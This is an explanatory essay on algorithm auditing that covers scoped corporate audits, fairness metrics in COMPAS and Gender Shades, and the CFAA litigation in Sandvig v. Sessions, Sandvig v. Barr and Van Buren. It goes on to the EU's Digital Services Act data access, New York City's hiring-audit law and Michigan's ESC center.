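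Chatbot audits also go out of date quickly. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes an audit of five chatbots on topics such as cancer and vaccines. The researchers collected the answers in February 2025, and the publisher announced the results in April 2026. ISD's 2026 audit used GPT-5.5, while the abortion pilot had used GPT-4o. An old audit is still evidence of what chatbots told people at the time, but someone has to repeat it before it can support a claim about current models.

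### Outside tests and inside access

An outsider who finds a gap often can't tell what caused it. Metaxa contrasts algorithm audits with financial ones, in which the company must hand over its records, and hopes that regulators will require similar cooperation from AI companies.

Two cases in Bandy's review show how access to a system can help auditors. Researchers who examined the code of a forensic DNA system in New York City found that an allegedly minor change had made it drop data and produce less accurate results. At LinkedIn, a team with access to the company's search system tested a new ranking on live users. The share of searches with gender-representative results rose from 50% to 95%, and the company adopted the ranking worldwide. Outsiders couldn't have run that test, though they might have measured the original imbalance.

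A company can decide what the auditor sees. *Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) describes how HireVue, which screens job candidates, hired an independent firm to audit it. The firm found no bias, but HireVue hadn't let it examine the most controversial features, such as facial analysis. Another screening company, Pymetrics, funded an audit of its own system, helped set the scope and co-authored the result. The system passed, but the audit didn't examine combinations of traits, so it could have missed a disadvantage specific to Black women.

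Nobody can limit the scope of outside testing in this way. Datta and colleagues, for example, found targeting that Google's settings page didn't disclose. But outside testing isn't always possible. ShotSpotter, which sells microphones and software that detect gunshots in cities, resisted a full audit. Geiger and colleagues consider an external one dangerous and infeasible, presumably because a tester would have to fire a gun in the street.

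### Whose problems, and whose measurements?

Bandy suspected that most audits came from English-speaking countries, and his own review covered only papers in English. *Mapping the Field of Algorithm Auditing* confirmed a strong skew toward the United States and English-language data. It also found that audits of group differences covered few traits and often treated gender and race as having two values. The geographic and language skew matters even if a platform runs identical software everywhere, because the software selects from different material in each country and language. For example, a finding about left- and right-leaning news in the United States may not hold in a country with six parties.

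Auditors also choose what to measure, and Bandy warns that they can almost always find some metric that suggests discrimination. A company can just as easily find one that suggests fairness. He recommends a clear metric and a convincing baseline. An audit of image searches for an occupation, for example, can compare the share of women in the pictures with the actual share of women in that occupation. This makes it harder to pick a convenient result, but people can still disagree about the baseline. Some may want image searches to show the workforce as it is, while others may want them to avoid reinforcing its imbalances.

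Geiger and colleagues think this kind of disagreement is often the central issue, and that auditors are wrong to treat it as a question of fact. Their examples include COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a criminal defendant will be charged again. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to be wrongly labeled high risk. COMPAS's maker replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups.

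Both statements can be true. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group and 25 of 100 in another will be charged again. A program labels 50 people in the first group high risk and is right about 30 of them, and it labels 25 in the second group and is right about 15. The label is correct 60% of the time in each group. But among people who won't be charged again, the program wrongly labels 20 of 50 in the first group, or 40%, and 10 of 75 in the second, or 13%. Measuring both rates accurately doesn't settle which kind of equality a court owes defendants.

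*Gender Shades* is the best reply to the criticism, because its measurements did change something. One company's software misclassified the gender of 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and 34.5% of darker-skinned women. Microsoft and IBM accepted the audit's findings and promised improvements, and two years later a follow-up found no significant differences by gender or skin color in the systems from the first audit. Some critics objected that more accurate software would also make police surveillance more effective. The auditors partly agreed, writing that even flawless facial analysis could be abused and that citizens should get to decide whether anyone uses it.

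## What became of the call to make platforms auditable, and what has ESC added?

"Auditing Algorithms" ends by calling for "regulation toward auditability". Sandvig and colleagues wanted governments to make it possible for outsiders to test platforms, rather than concentrate on published code or on punishing misbehavior. This meant an exception to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) for audits in the public interest. They also wanted scholarly associations to stop treating terms of service as binding on researchers. An ethics board would instead weigh the harm of breaking a platform's terms against the benefit, as the Belmont Report requires for other risks.

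Their other two requests were larger. They wanted money for "a kind of algorithm observatory" that would audit platforms routinely. They also wanted a public discussion of how algorithms should behave, because algorithm auditors had no equivalent of the accepted standards that financial auditors use to check a company's books.

One of the paper's legal examples was already out of date. The paper cited Andrew Auernheimer, whom a court had sentenced to three and a half years in prison for, in its description, sending web requests to AT&T's public site. In *United States v. Auernheimer* (2014), the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit threw out the conviction on April 11, almost six weeks before the Seattle presentation. The court did so because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district, as the Cyberlaw Clinic explained in *Third Circuit Vacates Andrew Auernheimer's CFAA Conviction*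 (2014), so the decision gave researchers little reassurance about scraping.

### The lawsuit

In June 2016 Sandvig and Karahalios, represented by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), sued the US attorney general over the CFAA. The computer scientists Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson of Northeastern University joined them, as did First Look Media Works, which publishes The Intercept. Hamilton and Langbort did not join the suit. The researchers faced no charges, but they wanted a ruling in advance that the government couldn't constitutionally punish their research.

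The law makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. A first offense can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five years if, for example, the offender acted for commercial gain. Appeals courts disagreed about whether breaking a website's terms counted as exceeding authorized access.

Sandvig and Karahalios were writing software to run sock puppets that would browse property sites while behaving like members of a particular race, and to scrape the listings each one saw. Mislove and Wilson wanted to study hiring sites by posing as employers, searching for candidates and recording how they were ranked. They would also invent job seekers who differed in traits such as race or gender and have them apply for invented jobs.

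Mislove and Wilson promised to label the jobs and applicants as fictitious to avoid misleading real people. In a traditional audit, the employer would read the label, which would ruin the experiment. Ranking software might not be affected by it, and since every profile would carry the same label, the label alone couldn't easily explain a gap between groups.

The government argued that the researchers had nothing to fear. Its 2014 policy for prosecutors said that charges "may not be warranted" when someone had only broken a website's terms, and a senior official swore that he didn't expect a prosecution. In *Sandvig v. Sessions* (2018), Judge John Bates of the US District Court for the District of Columbia replied that "many things that we do not expect in fact come to pass" and let the case proceed because the government had never promised not to prosecute.

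Bates then dismissed most of the case. He read the CFAA as covering what information a person obtains, whatever her purpose or method. In his view, scraping a public web page is only a particular way of using information that anyone may already see. Sandvig and Karahalios dropped out of the case because he thought their plan was legal. Only Mislove and Wilson's free-speech claim survived, because they intended to create false accounts to see pages that a site shows only to account holders, and Bates thought at this stage that the CFAA forbade that.

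Bates also called bots "simply technological tools" for gathering what people could collect by hand. He thus removed, at least for public pages, one of the paper's main reasons for preferring a crowd of human testers.

### The 2020 ruling and its gaps

Two years later Bates changed his mind about false accounts. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, which the US District Court for the District of Columbia decided on March 27, 2020, he held that breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the CFAA. In his reading, a person accesses a computer without authorization only if she bypasses an "authentication gate", such as a password meant to check that she is the person entitled to the information. Mislove and Wilson wouldn't be bypassing a gate, because they would log in with passwords they had created for their own test accounts and pay any fee the site charged.

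Bates gave reasons for reading the law narrowly. Terms of service are long, change often and go mostly unread, so they don't give people fair warning of what conduct is criminal. If breaking them were a crime, every website owner could in effect write criminal law. Courts also resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor and avoid readings that raise constitutional problems. Because he had found the research legal, he dismissed the case as moot and did not decide whether the First Amendment protects it.

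The researchers had got most of what they wanted, but Bates was a trial judge, so his ruling didn't bind other courts. He did not say whether it would be legal to use a real company's details to get through a check on CareerBuilder.com, as Wilson had once done. He also did not decide what happens when a website sends a researcher a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand to stop. He noted that breaking a site's terms might still have consequences under civil law.

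The law professor Eric Goldman thought these gaps were serious. In *Another Court Significantly Limits the Scope of Criminal CFAA*, a post on his blog, he pointed out that a website could still sue for breach of contract or for trespass on its servers. He wrote that he wouldn't volunteer for the research team unless the target websites cooperated.

Such worries had already stopped some research. In the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2020), the nonprofit Upturn reported that a joint project with a major university on hiring technology had not gone ahead because of websites' terms. Facebook had also refused the Knight First Amendment Institute's request to promise in its terms not to use the CFAA against genuine research and journalism. The lawsuit is more encouraging about research ethics review. Wilson testified that he had obtained funding for projects of this kind and approval from his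 ethics board, so at least one board did not treat a platform's rules as decisive.

### What the Supreme Court decided

The Supreme Court took up the same law in a case unrelated to research. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a police database for a license plate in return for money. He was allowed to use the database, but only for police work. On June 3, 2021, the Court ruled six to three that he had not exceeded his authorized access. The Congressional Research Service, in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), explains the rule using an example with two folders. A person who is allowed to open Folder Y doesn't break this law by opening it for a forbidden reason, but she may break it by opening Folder X, which is off limits to her.

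The majority described access as a gate that is either up or down, but in a footnote it declined to decide whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether a contract or policy can also close off part of a computer. So a website can't rely on the CFAA to enforce a ban on using its pages for research, but it might still try to use the law to enforce terms that put a whole section off limits.

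The ACLU's *Statement on Supreme Court Decision Removing Hurdles to Online Civil Rights Testing* goes further than the footnote, saying that breaking a website's terms is clearly not enough by itself for liability under the CFAA. In *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, the law professor Paul Ohm predicted that lower courts would reach a similar conclusion, because a clause buried in unread legal text is not much of a gate. He knew of no case about terms that simply closed off a file or folder.

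Ohm was less sure about cease-and-desist letters but, unlike most experts, argued that they should have legal force. He reasoned that a password has that force only because the law grants it, so the law can do the same for a clear letter to a particular person. His argument is a problem for auditors because a platform could wait until it noticed an audit and then send a letter to end it.

In the best-known dispute over such a letter, LinkedIn told hiQ Labs, a data analytics company, to stop copying LinkedIn members' public profiles. In 2022 a federal appeals court again sided with hiQ on the CFAA, but later that year a trial court found that hiQ had breached its contract with LinkedIn, partly through paid workers who opened false accounts. In 2014 Sandvig and his co-authors thought paid human testers were unlikely to break a platform's terms. The hiQ case suggests that assumption is safe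 only if the testers use their real identities.

Sandvig and his co-authors wanted an exception for audits in the public interest, but the courts instead narrowed the CFAA, and the narrower law protects everyone who scrapes. Ohm gives the example of Clearview AI, which copied millions of photographs from social media to build a face recognition system for the police. An exception would have required somebody to decide which projects serve the public. The narrower law avoids that decision, but it leaves harmful scraping to other laws.

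Christian Sandvig's lab says that the Supreme Court vindicated it in 2022 and cited its work. The ruling came in 2021, and it cited the lab's work indirectly. According to the ACLU, the Court cited the brief filed for Sandvig, Karahalios and others, along with government testimony from their lawsuit. The brief lists Sweeney's study and *Gender Shades* among its authorities, but not the 2014 paper.

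The lab also says "we changed the definition of hacking in the United States", which overstates its role. The Court based its decision mainly on the meaning of the word "so" in the phrase "entitled so to obtain". The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court relied on this close reading even though policy arguments were prominent in the briefs.

### Access by right

American courts reduced the legal risk of some audits, but they didn't require platforms to help. Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act does require this of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers who want to study "systemic risks", which include threats to fundamental rights, can apply through a national regulator for internal data. A wider group of researchers is entitled to data that is already public on the platform. The access to internal data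 is close to Pasquale's idea of confidential inspection by trusted experts, although it covers data as well as the workings of algorithms.

The detailed rules for researchers' access to platforms' internal data took effect only on October 29, 2025. That same month, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly because X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data by methods such as scraping. Sandvig and his co-authors had worried that researchers would be punished for breaking terms like these.

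Article 40 still doesn't give researchers everything they would need for an audit. Internal data may show what real users saw, but testing whether gender caused a difference may require an experiment with false accounts, which the article gives researchers no general right to create. Researchers also depend on the platform to supply complete data.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, has set out six methods regulators could use to inspect platforms. Five closely match the 2014 designs, with a user survey in place of the noninvasive user audit. The sixth uses a platform's official interface for outside programs, which "Auditing Algorithms" treated as a kind of scraping. A regulator that can compel disclosure could carry out a code audit, which Sandvig and his co-authors thought platforms would never allow.

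New York City requires audits instead of opening systems to outsiders. Under Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer may not use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants who live in the city. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75.

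This gives auditors a common measure, but not the kind of standard discussed in the 2014 paper, because the law sets no minimum ratio. Local Law 144 itself doesn't stop an employer that publishes a poor result from continuing to use the tool.

Few employers have published anything. For a 2024 study, a team including J. Nathan Matias and Briana Vecchione had 155 students check 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The rest weren't necessarily breaking the law, which covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify, so outsiders can't tell whether an employer that has published nothing is exempt or ignoring the law.

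The city hasn't done much to find out. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The agency had received only two complaints in two years, which is unsurprising because applicants seldom know what software ranked them.

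### What ESC has done

Michigan's Center for Ethics, Society, and Computing had a soft launch in March 2019 and opened in January 2020, so it played no part in starting the lawsuit. Sandvig was its director by the time the Supreme Court ruled. But he had sued as a private citizen, not on behalf of the university, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Supreme Court ruling that limits hacking law supports UMSI researcher* (2021). The ACLU brief mentions the center only to identify him.

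The Center for Ethics, Society, and Computing goes by ESC, pronounced "escape", after the key that interrupts a program. Its mission statement, on the page *About*, commits it to intervening when computing reproduces inequality, deception, racism or sexism. The center describes itself as feminist and "justice-focused", and says it works with educators, workers, industry and policymakers. Its sponsors are Michigan's School of Information, its Department of Communication and Media, and the Center for Political Studies. The mission statement doesn't mention auditing, though auditing is one way to pursue the center's aims.

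Much of the center's work is broader than auditing. For example, it offers teaching material on Project Green Light, a Detroit program in which police watch live video from cameras at private businesses. Christian Sandvig's lab calls the program one of the country's most controversial surveillance systems and says it includes automated face recognition. The material helps people understand and debate the program, but it isn't an algorithm audit because it doesn't systematically test what the software does.

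ESC's clearest contribution to auditing is the 2026 book *Auditing AI*, which it commissioned and helped to fund. MIT Press publishes the book, which is free to read online, according to the ESC Center's *Auditing AI Book Released*. Its eleven authors, who call themselves the Marquand House Collective, include Sandvig, Karahalios, Eslami, Metaxa and Matias, as well as Esha Bhandari, the ACLU lawyer who was lead counsel on the Supreme Court brief. The center brought together people who had already been running audits and fighting for the right to run them, mostly outside ESC.

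The book is for companies, journalists and policymakers as well as researchers. It covers the parts of a sound audit, how to interpret the results and what people can do about them. The 2014 paper said much less about acting on the results. It called its proposals "both anti-capitalist and pro-competition", whereas the publisher presents the book as a roadmap to changes "that benefit companies and the public alike".

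Besides ESC, the book's funders were the MacArthur Foundation, a lab at the Institute for Advanced Study, and a technology ethics lab run by the University of Notre Dame and IBM. *Gender Shades* tested IBM's face analysis software, among other systems. The book describes well-known failures, such as false arrests after face recognition errors and hiring software that preferred men. It then turns to audits that led governments or companies to change their practices. Those cases show that audits can work, but not how often they do.
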